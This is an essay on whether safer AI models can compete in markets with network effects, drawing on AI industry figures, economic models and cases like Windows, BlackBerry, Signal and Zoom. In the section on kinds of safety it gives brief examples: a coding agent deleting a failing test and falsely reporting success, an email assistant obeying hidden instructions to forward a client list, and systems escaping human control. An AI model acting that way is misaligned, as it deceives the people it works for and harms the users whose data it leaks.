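# Can safer AI models win markets shaped by ecosystems and network effects?

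## What is a safer AI model, and what would count as winning?

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and code, and can then answer questions, write, and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), and Anthropic (Claude) make the strongest ones. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that backs Anthropic, estimates in its annual market study, *2026* (2026), that companies spend about $177 billion a year on using AI, more than four times as much as a year before.

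These companies also compete on safety, or say they do. It is hard to tell how much this helps them, because a customer who picks a model also picks its ecosystem of developer tools, connections to other software, cloud sellers and trained users. A safer model could still lose to a rival that more people already use.

Anthropic is the natural test because it has written safety into its legal structure. In its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company calls its status as a public benefit corporation "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. That status obliges it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), but its commitment to safety may not have caused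 that growth.

### How models reach customers

Most people encounter these models in a chat app, where they type a question and read the answer. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes an interview in which OpenAI's Adam Fry said ChatGPT grew from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. Users choose a chat app on their own and can try another the same day.

Businesses more often buy through an API, which lets their own software send requests to a model. An insurer might build a tool that reads claims, send each claim to Claude, and pay for the amount of text sent and received. The insurer's customers may never learn whose model read their claims. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, some $13.1 billion, came from businesses that paid by use.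 Many of those businesses can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

Coding agents are a third channel. These programs use a model to read a company's software, change it and test the result, with a person loosely supervising. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* considers Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the biggest driver of the company's growth. Businesses also spend more on coding than on any other type of AI application. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, gives Menlo's estimates of $34 billion a year for coding tools and $25 billion for chatbots and office assistants.

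Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude alongside the computing power they rent to businesses, so a company with an Amazon account can add Claude without signing up a new supplier. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar that passed through their clouds in 2025, according to a Reuters calculation cited in 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Both also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and sell competing models.

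Private users choose chat apps, engineers choose APIs and coding agents, and purchasing departments buy through cloud suppliers they approved years ago. Safety therefore has to appeal to each of these groups, which do not all want the same thing from it.

### Four things sold as safety

Economists and safety researchers usually sort AI risks by cause. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) follows an international scientific report in listing malicious use, malfunction, and systemic risks, which come from many organisations relying on the same few systems. These categories suit a regulator, but who benefits from the protection matters more to what sells. "Malfunction" includes both a wrong figure in a spreadsheet and a system that escapes human control, although preventing them benefits different people.

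Reliability and security for the buyer come closest to ordinary product quality. If an accounting firm uses an AI assistant to read incoming email, a reliable assistant won't invent invoice numbers, and a secure one won't follow hidden instructions in a hostile email to forward the client list. The firm benefits directly from both, so it has a reason to pay for them.

Preventing misuse protects people other than the AI company's customers. When a chat app refuses to help a fraudster write a convincing bank message aimed at elderly customers, it protects the people who would have lost their savings, most of whom have never paid the AI company anything. Honest customers can be worse off. A security engineer who asks about a flaw in their employer's own software may get the same refusal as an attacker. The AI company may also keep logs of requests to detect abuse, while a law firm wants no copy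 of its requests kept. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists data retention among the reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, along with some unpopular models and a strong release from OpenAI.

Alignment is a property of the model itself, the degree to which it pursues the aims its developers and users intend, including being honest with them. If a programmer tells a coding agent to make a failing test pass, a badly aligned agent deletes the test and reports success, while a well-aligned one fixes the fault or admits that it could not. Buyers would pay for this kind of alignment because they benefit from it directly, and it is hard to distinguish from reliability. Choi and colleagues describe far more severe failures, in which a very capable system becomes uncontrollable and acts against human interests. Preventing these failures benefits everybody,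 but each customer's share of the benefit is tiny, so buyers would mostly leave it to others.

The last of the four is the company's conduct. If an AI company finishes a model in March and holds it back until June for more testing, its customers have to wait three months or go elsewhere, but the public gains if the tests turn up something dangerous. A company can also turn down business or attach conditions to it. Anthropic fell out with one of its customers, the United States Department of War, over limits on the military use of its models that were meant to protect other people. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk. On August 27, 2026, a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to the timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

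Anthropic's governance also bears on whether its models count as safer. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the company's board, and the company's charter states its purpose as the long-term benefit of humanity. Critics doubt how much these arrangements constrain the company. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and as a sign that it would slow development of the strongest models only if the rest of the industry did too.

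Surveys tend not to separate these kinds of safety. When Menlo asked businesses in 2024 why they changed models, the most common answer in the passage quoted by Willison (2024) was "security and safety considerations", at 46%. Executives worried only about leaked files and executives worried about bioterrorism would both have chosen that answer. The figure is therefore good evidence that buyers care about some kind of security or safety, but not that they would pay to protect strangers.

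### Terms from economics

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, or as others build more products that work with it. If many firms use Claude, software companies have reason to write connectors for it, which make Claude more useful to other firms. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, an essay on concentration in AI, judges such effects weaker for AI models than for social media. This makes sense, since people can get answers from ChatGPT even if none of their friends use it. The essay is more concerned about a loop in which users generate data, the data improve the model and the better model attracts users. Citing other research, Choi and colleagues caution that this loop may be weak where learning soon levels off.

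A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time, data or habit by changing supplier. A company whose engineers have built their automatic checks and written instructions around Claude Code would have to redo part of that work for a rival's agent. Analysts at PitchBook (2026) attribute Anthropic's lasting advantage to deep integration of this kind rather than to its model's lead over OpenAI's, which was 10.6 points on a coding test at the time.

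Multi-homing means using two or more competing products at once. In a survey of 100 executives at large companies, 78% said their firm used OpenAI's models in production and 44% said the same of Anthropic's, The Decoder reports. The two figures add up to 122%, so at least 22% of the firms must have been using both. (The venture capital firm a16z, which ran the survey, invests in OpenAI.)

A market with strong network effects tips when it moves to one dominant product. After that, a better product may come too late. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's share fell below half in 2026 as Gemini grew. ChatGPT had been far ahead for years, which had made chat apps look like a market that could tip.

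A credence good is a product whose quality buyers cannot judge well even after using it. For example, an office that runs a model for a year without being attacked may still not know whether the model would have leaked the client list under attack.

An externality is a harm or benefit to people who are not party to a sale, such as the pensioners the fraudster writes to. Choi and colleagues use a simple model to show why externalities distort the decision to release an AI system. A safe system earns its maker a profit of 1 and gives consumers a benefit of C. An unsafe one causes society a loss of D, but its maker pays only L in liability, so the externality is D − L. If the system has probability λ of being unsafe and there is only one period, the maker expects to gain from releasing it when (1 − λ) exceeds λL, which means λ is below 1/(1 + L). Society as a whole expects to gain when λ is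 below (1 + C)/(1 + C + D).

With the invented values C = 1, D = 100 and L = 20, the company profits on average from releasing any model with less than a 4.8% chance of disaster, but society gains only if the chance is below about 2%. Releases between those two limits are profitable for the company but a net loss for society. Raising the liability to D/(1 + C), here 50, would close the gap. Without this or a similar measure, a firm that releases only models below the 2% limit gives up profit that a less careful rival can take.

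### Three ways to win

Winning can mean leading the market. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used this sense in December 2025 when he told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's revenue would quite probably pass OpenAI's within a year. Which company leads depends on the measure. 岳 reports Menlo's estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on models through APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. A survey from August 2026 instead asked companies which platform they mainly build their agents on. Of the 162 that named one, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic, according to Marshall (2026) in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*. Both results can be right because a few very heavy users strongly affect total spending but count as only a few companies in the survey. In the consumer market, Claude is "just not competitive", according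 to Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

A more modest way to win is to survive profitably as a smaller supplier, with enough loyal customers to pay for the next model. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, which Rijo reports was the only profitable quarter among those it disclosed. It is doubtful that Anthropic could now choose to stay small. Kahn puts its commitments to buy cloud computing at no less than $475 billion, much of it due regardless of customer demand, and the company tells investors that it must increase revenue rapidly to pay. That need for growth leaves it less room to turn customers away.

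The third way to win is to make rivals match the company's safety, which is the hope behind what people in the industry call a "race to the top". For example, one company publishes the results of its tests for dangerous abilities, large customers start asking its rivals for the same, and within a year every company publishes them. The first company may gain no sales from this, and it loses its selling point once its rivals catch up. For people outside the industry, this is still the best of the three outcomes. If one safer model took the whole market, it would protect them from careless competitors, but hospitals and banks would all depend on the same system, and any fault in it would affect them all at once.

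On the optimistic view, safer models win because buyers avoid products that fail them and drop suppliers whose products do harm. On the sceptical view, buyers pay to protect themselves but not strangers, so the market goes to whoever arrives first with the strongest model and the largest ecosystem.

Choi and colleagues' model of two competing firms allows for both outcomes. If both firms release early and only one system proves safe, its maker has the market to itself in the next period. If one firm releases early while the other waits to test, and the early system proves safe, the early firm keeps more than half the market even after its rival arrives. The optimistic result depends on the assumption that a period of use reveals to everyone which system was unsafe. That is realistic for an AI model that invents invoice numbers. But if a model would fail only under a rare attack, or only once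 it became much more capable, customers may go on buying it for years without finding out.

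## When can a better product beat one with more users?

Even a customer who can tell which of two AI models is safer may stay with the riskier one if their colleagues already know it and their other software connects to it. In the 1980s economists began to work out when a better product can overcome this kind of advantage. They were thinking of telephones, typewriters and video recorders, but a simple version of their reasoning applies to any two competing products.

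### How big a lead does it take?

Suppose two products cost the same and each person uses only one. Economists usually split a product's value into a benefit the user would get even if nobody else used it and a benefit that grows with the number of users, as Gandal does in a 2002 survey of the field. Let d be the safer product's quality lead, or how much more it is worth than its rival, leaving out the benefit from other users. Let b be the strength of the network effect, or how much more a product is worth when everyone uses it than when nobody else does. Let t be the strength of personal taste, or how strongly the keenest fans of either product prefer it when quality and popularity are equal.

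Now place the users evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with the safer product's keenest fans at 0 and the rival's at 1. If a share s of people use the safer product, a user at point x gets

d + bs − tx from the safer product, and

b(1 − s) − t(1 − x) from the rival,

leaving out whatever the two products have in common. Somewhere on the line there is a user who finds them equally good, and for that user d + b(2s − 1) = t(2x − 1). Everyone to the left of that user picks the safer product, so x is also its market share. Replacing x with s and rearranging gives

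s = 1/2 + d / (2(t − b)).

This formula works as long as b is smaller than t, and the share can't go above 100%. The table shows the results when t = 1, first for a safer product that is ahead on quality and then for one that is behind by the same amount.

| Network effect (b) | Share if d = 0.2 | Share if d = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0% or 100%, depending on the start | 0% or 100%, depending on the start |

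Moderate network effects help the better product. Quality alone would give it 60% of users. If the strength of the network effect, b, is 0.5, its larger following makes it more attractive, which raises its share to 65%, then 67.5%, and eventually 70%. At b = 0.8, the same small lead in quality is enough for it to take the whole market.

Once b is larger than t, the outcome depends on which product people adopted first. Suppose b = 1.5 and everyone already uses the rival. The user who likes the safer product most would get d = 0.2 by switching alone, but gets b − t = 0.5 by staying. That user stays, and so does everyone else, since they like the safer product less. Switching would start only if d were above 0.5. Yet even at d = 0.2, 60% of users would be better off if everyone switched together.

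In this case, the formula gives 30% as the share of users the safer product needs before its growth sustains itself. If its share is lower, its users drift back to the rival, and if it is higher, each new user makes the next one more willing to join, until the safer product has the whole market. With equal quality it would need 50%, so being better lowers the threshold, but the safer product still has to win 30% of users while its network is smaller than the rival's.

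### Which kinds of safety count towards the lead

The lead d includes only the safety that buyers value for themselves, minus the value to them of any capability they lose. Suppose a safer model prevents harm worth 1 per user. Users would have suffered 0.3 of that harm themselves, through leaked files and wrong invoices, and strangers, such as fraud victims, would have suffered the other 0.7. Suppose the model also refuses some legitimate requests, which reduces its value to the user by 0.1. The lead is then 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. This is below the 0.5 needed to start a switch in the last example, so the market stays with the rival, even though society would gain 0.9 per user if everyone switched.

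The safer model's lead shrinks further if buyers doubt its maker's safety claims. If they see only an even chance that the model is as safe as claimed, they value its safety at 0.15 instead of 0.3, and d falls to 0.05. Slightly more refusals would make d negative, and network effects would then work against the safer model, as in the right-hand column of the table.

Buyers who face legal liability or care about the victims will count part of the 0.7. Protection for strangers can also spread as part of a product that people buy for other reasons. If the training that stops a model from leaking its user's files also makes the model harder for criminals to misuse, customers who buy it to protect their own files can help protect strangers too.

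### Why users wait for one another

In the example with b = 1.5, people stay with the rival because they expect others to stay. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, built their theory around such expectations. In their model, buyers first predict how many customers each firm will have, firms then decide how much to sell, and in equilibrium the buyers' predictions are correct. When the firms' products don't work together, the same costs and tastes can lead to several outcomes, including some where the firms share the market and others where one firm has all of it just because buyers expected it to. Roughly, one firm can end up alone if the network benefit is at least as large as the most anyone would pay for the product without other users.

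*Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey by Farrell and Klemperer (2007), explains Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's idea of "excess inertia", in which people keep an old product although society would gain if they switched. One cause is that the first people to switch bear most of the burden. Farrell and Saloner compared users in this position to penguins that want to dive for fish but fear that the first one in will meet a predator.

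Switching to a new product can also be a mistake. If newcomers rush to it, those who cannot leave the old one are stuck with a shrinking network, and the newcomers have no reason to consider that loss. Staying with the old product may therefore be right for the market as a whole, even if the new one would be better for someone starting afresh.

The winner can also depend on chance. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes a model in which people arrive one by one, in random order, to choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. At first everyone chooses their favourite. But if many of A's fans happen to arrive early, A improves so much that B's fans choose it too from then on.

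Suppose each adopter improves the technology they choose, A or B, by the same amount. A's fans would switch once B led by 20 adopters, and B's fans would switch once A led by 10. A is the better choice for the group overall because its fans have the stronger preference, but Arthur's formula gives it only about a two-in-three chance of winning.

Arthur deliberately left out some things that matter in real markets. Nobody in the model owns A or B, so nobody can cut its price to win early users, and people consider only past adoption, not what later adopters will do. AI companies own their models and can cut prices, so luck probably matters less to them than it does in Arthur's model. But in a later version of the work, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) found that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in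 worse.

Network effects can also work through a second group, such as the software companies that write programs for the most popular operating system. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole argue that most network effects arise in this indirect way. This is one reason an office worried about the security of Windows might keep it if a more secure system could not run the office's programs.

Rochet and Tirole also point out that these effects are weaker when people use several products. Shops accept several kinds of credit card and many shoppers carry more than one, so a card with fewer users can still be worth having. The formula above assumes that everyone picks a single product, so it overstates the risk of tipping where people can easily use two.

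### Do worse products really persist?

In theory, a worse product can keep its market, but economists disagree about how often this happens. Their usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the letters on an early typewriter so that its metal arms would jam less often. Remington took over production in 1873. By the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals soon offered other layouts.

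Touch typing then made a typewriter's usefulness depend on whether typists knew its layout. Instructors taught touch typing on Remington's layout, so employers bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that employers had. Other manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily learn a new layout, so the manufacturers adopted Remington's. David concluded that the industry had settled "on the wrong system". He cited as evidence US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists who switched to a layout patented by August Dvorak became fast enough to repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

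*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) disputes the story that QWERTY beat a better keyboard, the Dvorak. A 1999 article from The Economist, reposted by the Independent Institute, says that August Dvorak ran the Navy's tests of his keyboard himself while owning its patent, and that the official report leaves it unclear whether the comparison was fair. In 1956 the General Services Administration, a US government agency, ran a more careful study and found that QWERTY typists were about as fast as Dvorak typists, or faster.

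The keyboard dispute was about economic policy as well as typing speed. In Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), Liebowitz and Margolis complained that people were using the keyboard story as part of a case against free markets. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997), David called their way of classifying such cases misleading as a guide to economic policy.

The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for the QWERTY effect in a laboratory, and no inferior product survived. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their conclusion that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. But people in a laboratory can leave a bad product more easily because they don't have to give up years of training or replace an office full of machines.

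If Liebowitz and Margolis are right that QWERTY is at most a few percent slower, its success may show that a slightly better product can lose, but not that a much better one can. Farrell and Klemperer give an example in which QWERTY is 5% slower and typists spend a fifth of their working time typing. New typists who learn QWERTY then give up about 1% of their earnings, even though they have no old habits to unlearn. They must value using the same layout as everyone else at least that much. Yet keyboards have weak network effects by most standards, because people mostly type on their own and can change the layout.

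Liebowitz and Margolis later collected evidence on computer software, a closer comparison for AI. They found that sales tended to follow trade reviewers' ratings, even when a product faced an established leader. Microsoft's Excel, for example, overtook Lotus 1-2-3, the leading spreadsheet of the 1980s. If network effects had decided these markets, good reviews should not have been enough to displace a leader.

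Farrell and Klemperer report a reply from Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein, who accept that a better product can beat one with more users, but only in periods when a market is wide open. They argue that high quality was necessary for success but did not guarantee it. Excel also fits their account, since it took the lead as offices moved from DOS to Windows and had to replace much of their software anyway. This evidence suggests that a safer product has a good chance while customers are still choosing, but a much worse one after they have settled on a product.

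Many markets never settle on one product at all. Simcoe and Watson (2016), in *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering*, describe lasting splits and rival standards in several industries, including railways, operating systems and instant messaging. But a split market can still tip later if network effects grow stronger. Early buyers of video recorders mostly wanted to record television programmes, so it made little difference which type their neighbours owned. Then video rental shops spread, and they stocked more films in the more popular format. Sony's Betamax lost to VHS in most countries, although some people thought Betamax was the better system. (Liebowitz and Margolis disagree about that as well.)

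### Getting past an installed base

The most direct way for a newcomer to overcome a rival's installed base is to make its product work with what the rival's customers already use. Honeywell did this in the 1960s with a program that let its computers run software written for IBM's. A new AI model could do something similar by accepting requests written for a rival's API.

In the earlier market with b = 1.5, everyone used the rival. If the two products become partly compatible, users of each get half the usual benefit from users of the other. The part of the network benefit that depends on which product someone chooses then falls to 0.75, and the safer product's share rises from zero to 90%. With full compatibility its share is 60%, the same as without network effects, because having more users no longer gives it an extra advantage.

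The rival has 100% of the market without compatibility but would keep 40% under full compatibility. This fits Katz and Shapiro's finding that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, even when society as a whole would gain, while small firms tend to want it. Whether products become compatible therefore depends largely on whether the small firm can act alone. It can do so with a converter like Honeywell's, unless the large firm can block it, but a common standard needs the large firm's agreement.

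Customers can also avoid the problem by using both products. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) counts this, along with converters, as a route to compatibility. Many households bought a DVD player and kept their video recorder, so they got better pictures and could still record and play their old tapes.

A newcomer can also pay people to join. In the same example, a discount of just over 0.3, added to the quality lead of 0.2, would persuade the safer product's keenest fans to switch, but a discount of 0.2 would win nobody. The company could stop discounting once it had more than 30% of users. Arthur similarly found that small government subsidies do nothing for a technology the market has abandoned, while large ones can drive out the leader.

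Liebowitz and Margolis argue that ownership and contracts can solve many network problems. The owner of a better product can afford to lose money on early users because it will recover the losses from later ones. Farrell and Klemperer agree that this can work under favourable conditions but doubt that it usually does, because companies have trouble predicting distant profits and borrowing against them. They also think price wars over early users probably favour established firms.

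A company can recover a discount on a safer product only from what later customers will pay, and they won't pay to protect strangers either. In the earlier example, the 0.7 of harm prevented to other people therefore doesn't increase the discount the company can afford.

Newcomers with less money can start with a niche. Suppose the average buyer still has a d of 0.2, but hospitals have a d of 0.6 because a leaked patient record does them so much harm. If hospitals care mainly about what other hospitals use, their d is above the 0.5 needed to switch, and they will switch even if nobody else does. Apple survived for years as a minority choice in computers. The risk is that the niche stops being separate. Farrell and Klemperer compare niche products to small languages, which lose speakers as the main language becomes more useful.

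Large customers can move a market by themselves. If a government department accounts for a third of all purchases and switches to the safer product, that product passes the 30% threshold and other buyers have reason to follow. Buyers may even follow a company that they only expect to win. The IBM PC competed as a new system against the established CP/M. Living Economics, summarising later work by Katz and Shapiro, attributes part of the PC's success to IBM's reputation, which led buyers to expect it to succeed.

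When none of this works, a newcomer may need a far better product or a new generation of technology. Andy Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, had a rule of thumb that an incompatible product must be "ten times better" to displace an established one. Bresnahan and Greenstein's history of the computer industry suggests that newcomers need a smaller advantage during a major change in technology. They also need less of an advantage in a fast-growing market, because new customers have nothing to replace and soon outnumber the old ones.

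If the market in the example grows by a quarter, newcomers make up only 20% of all users, so the safer product would stay below the 30% threshold even if it won them all. If the market triples, the safer product needs only 45% of the newcomers to reach the threshold. Business spending on AI is growing quickly too. Some of that growth comes from existing customers spending more, but the part that comes from new customers gives a better product a chance to compete.

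## Did security, privacy or safety win earlier platform markets?

A safer newcomer has its best chance in a fast-growing market, but every firm in such a market also has a reason to leave safety until later. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, argued this about software in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). At the time, almost every personal computer ran Microsoft Windows, which was notoriously easy to attack. Microsoft could afford good security engineers, so Anderson looked to its incentives for an explanation.

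### Why a firm might add security last

Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy. Together with network effects and switching costs, this tends to leave a market with one dominant firm, so a firm that spends an extra year on security may get almost nothing. Anderson thought these conditions made it rational to follow what people called the Microsoft philosophy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version ...".

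To come first, the firm needs other companies to write programs for its product. Anderson argued that successful firms court these developers even more than they court users, and security makes developers' work harder. For example, a secure operating system might let a photo program open only the pictures its user has approved. The developer then has to write the permission requests and decide what happens when the user refuses. The developer would finish sooner on a system that lets every program open everything. Most developers will write for that system first, and users will choose it because it has more programs.

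Firms racing to win a market tend to leave security work to users. In *Economics*, a textbook chapter revised in 2020, Anderson gives an example from the 1990s, when Microsoft and Netscape were competing for the browser market. Their browsers left users to judge whether a website's security certificate was genuine, and criminals took advantage with fake sites. A rival scheme would have required banks to issue a certificate to every customer who shopped online, which would have cost too much.

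Buyers can't tell whether a product is secure, so they don't punish the firm for poor security. Anderson explains this with economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Suppose half the cars are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car accepts that, so only bad cars stay on sale and the price falls to $1,000. Customers who can't judge a program's security won't pay extra for it either, so firms gain little by improving it.

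People will pay even less to protect others than to protect themselves. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that someone who would happily spend $100 to protect their own computer would probably not spend $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon.

Once the firm has won the market, it can add security. Anderson and Tyler Moore wrote in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that firms then add too much of it, to lock their customers in. One of Anderson's examples is a laser printer that checks whether its toner cartridge comes from the printer's maker and, if not, quietly drops from 1,200 dots per inch to 300.

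If Anderson is right, we would expect the leader in a young market to be careless about security, and a safer rival that makes developers' work harder to fall behind. The leader would improve its security after it had won, partly for its own benefit.

### Windows before and after 2002

Microsoft had already won the PC operating system market before it turned to security. In 1999 a US federal court found that Windows had held at least 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible computers for the previous couple of years. The network effect behind Windows' share was strong, since developers wrote programs for the PC first and for Apple's Mac later, if at all. Anderson adds that the PC was easier to write programs for.

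Customers could see the results of weak security, even if they couldn't see the causes. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* names attacks including Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You" as the background to the company's change of course. On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates, the company's chairman, sent all employees a memo about what he called Trustworthy Computing, which The Register printed in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). Gates wrote that when a new feature conflicted with security, "we need to choose security". He also gave a commercial reason. Microsoft was about to sell web services under the name .NET, and he expected people to stay away if they didn't trust its software.

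Microsoft planned to take 7,000 programmers off development in February 2002 for security training, according to USENIX's slide *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*. It then built security checks into each stage of its work, which Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing at 10* calls the most visible response to Bill Gates's memo. Outsiders found the results hard to judge at first. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) warned within days of the memo that trustworthiness is harder to measure than speed or features. But by 2012, experts inside and outside the company agreed that Windows had become much harder to break into, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing*.

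Anderson agrees that exploitable flaws in Windows became fewer and shorter-lived, although attackers improved too. The chapter also cites Peter Gutmann's complaint that Microsoft put much more effort into protecting premium video than into protecting users' credit card numbers. Gutmann's complaint fits the prediction that security added late serves the firm, but fixing thousands of ordinary flaws served users as well.

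None of this changed Microsoft's market share much. StatCounter, which estimates usage from visits to websites, still put Windows at about 95% of desktop computers at the start of 2009. Microsoft had kept its market despite poor security, so it had little share left to gain by improving.

*Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) proposes a model in which security matters far more. Hackers prefer to attack the platform with more users, so the leader has to keep spending on security to hold its position. In equilibrium, a platform's share equals the square root of the ratio of its rival's vulnerability to its own. If this refers to the ratio between the two shares, a platform with a quarter of its rival's vulnerability would be twice as big. Windows had more than 20 times the Mac's share in 2009, so the Mac would have had to be more than 400 times as vulnerable. That is hard to believe, so something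 other than security must explain most of the gap.

However, the Windows case does not prove that a secure rival would have lost, because the Mac of the 1990s also had little built-in protection. It was safer largely because it was rare and most malware writers targeted the system with the most machines to infect, an advantage that shrinks as a product gains users.

### BlackBerry against the iPhone and Android

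BlackBerry is a better test, because it sold security from the start and once had a large share of the market. Its maker, Research In Motion, encrypted customers' email and let employers' IT departments erase lost phones remotely. Governments and banks bought BlackBerrys partly for these reasons. According to the research firm Gartner, BlackBerry accounted for about 20% of the world's smartphone sales in 2009, compared with 14% for the iPhone and 4% for Android. In the last quarter of 2016, BlackBerry sold about 208,000 of the 432 million smartphones sold worldwide, or less than 0.1%.

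These buyers could see the difference in safety better than most, because IT departments employed specialists and government agencies certified the phones. But the specialists lost control of the choice when employees bought iPhones for themselves and asked to use them at work. The network effect also came to work against BlackBerry. When BlackBerry launched a new operating system in January 2013, it offered about 70,000 apps, while Apple had more than ten times as many.

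Apple also reduced BlackBerry's lead in security. The July 2008 software update that brought the App Store to the iPhone let companies connect the phone to their own email systems and erase it remotely. A year later, Apple added encryption for data stored on the phone. By then, an iPhone only had to be secure enough for an IT department to approve it, even if it was less secure than a BlackBerry.

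Apple's success fits poorly with Anderson's argument that burdening developers sends them elsewhere. From 2008 Apple reviewed every app before selling it and kept each app away from the others' files, but developers came anyway because iPhone owners were worth reaching. Android, which had looser rules and ran on cheaper phones, took 82% of sales in the last quarter of 2016, and the iPhone took 18%. Anderson describes iPhone buyers as paying more for better security and less choice. Apple still made most of the industry's profit, so a firm can burden its developers and do very well if customers want its product enough for other reasons.

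### Signal against WhatsApp

Network effects are strongest in messaging, where an app is useless to someone whose friends are all on another one. Meta's WhatsApp had 2 billion monthly users in 2020, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *WhatsApp surpasses 3 billion monthly users*. Cryptographers often call Signal, a small non-profit rival, the gold standard of secure messaging, according to *On the Virtues of Information Security in the UK Climate Movement* (2025).

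Fortune (2021) reported that in January 2021, WhatsApp told its users to accept new terms on sharing their information with Facebook or lose their accounts. Users in the European Union and the United Kingdom got different terms. This episode is the closest of the five cases to an experiment because WhatsApp cost the same and worked the same way, but millions of people suddenly had a reason to worry about their privacy. It is an imperfect experiment because Elon Musk also told his followers to "Use Signal" that week.

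People installed Signal 50.6 million times in January 2021, up from 992,000 a year earlier, according to *WhatsApp Rivals See Nearly 1,200% Growth Ahead of Privacy Policy Deadline* (Chan, 2021). Installs fell to about 7 million in February and 2.8 million in April. In the first four months of 2021, WhatsApp's installs were down 43% from the same period a year earlier, but at 172.3 million they still far exceeded Signal's 64.6 million.

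Most of the people who installed another app kept WhatsApp too. Aarhus University's *Are we really free to choose how we communicate online?* summarises a study by Carla Griggio, Midas Nouwens and Clemens Klokmose of what users did after WhatsApp announced its new terms. It reports that 26% wanted to switch to other apps because of the terms, a quarter of those managed it, and only 0.5% of all users uninstalled WhatsApp. The main obstacles were the network effect, differences between the apps' features, and the nuisance of having contacts spread over several apps. Stated intentions gave a very different impression. In Brazil, where almost everyone with a messaging app had WhatsApp, 13.7% of respondents to a survey quoted in eMarketer's *WhatsApp* said they planned to stop using it.

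Many of those who left WhatsApp may not have moved to a safer app. Telegram gained 161 million installs in the same four months, two and a half times as many as Signal. WhatsApp protects every personal chat with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and receiver read the messages, but Telegram does this only if users choose a "secret" chat. One of the German users interviewed for *Social Media Journeys* (2025) joined Telegram "because of data security" and later moved to Signal after deciding it was more secure.

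WhatsApp passed 3 billion monthly users in 2025. By then, Signal had about 218 million total downloads, about 30% of them from those four months of 2021 (Lee, 2025, *All Signals Point Up for App's Downloads and MAUs*). Signal kept growing, but most people used it as a second app, while groups such as activists and journalists used it as their first choice.

Signal's biggest effect on safety came through its competitor, WhatsApp. In 2016, long before the dispute over terms, WhatsApp adopted Signal's encryption method, which benefited people who had never heard of Signal. Competition probably didn't force WhatsApp to do this, since Signal was tiny at the time and its developers wanted others to use their method. WhatsApp also didn't copy everything that makes Signal private. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, welcomes WhatsApp's use of the technology but wants the public to understand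 the limits of WhatsApp's privacy, according to PhoneArena.

### Zoom in 2020

Zoom, a video meeting service, grew fastest while news reports were criticizing its security. Zoom reported that its daily meeting participants rose from at most 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020. The number reached 300 million in April. These figures count someone who joined three meetings in a day three times. The main cause of the growth was the pandemic, which made office workers and students stay home.

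Zoom's security failures were serious. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption since at least 2016 while providing weaker encryption. Competition Policy International reports that Zoom had also secretly installed a small web server on users' computers to let them join meetings faster. Installing the server resembles the trade-off Anderson described, except that Zoom gave up security to please users instead of developers. Strangers also broke into meetings, a practice known as "Zoombombing", and Reuters (2020) reported that the rocket company SpaceX had banned its employees from using the app.

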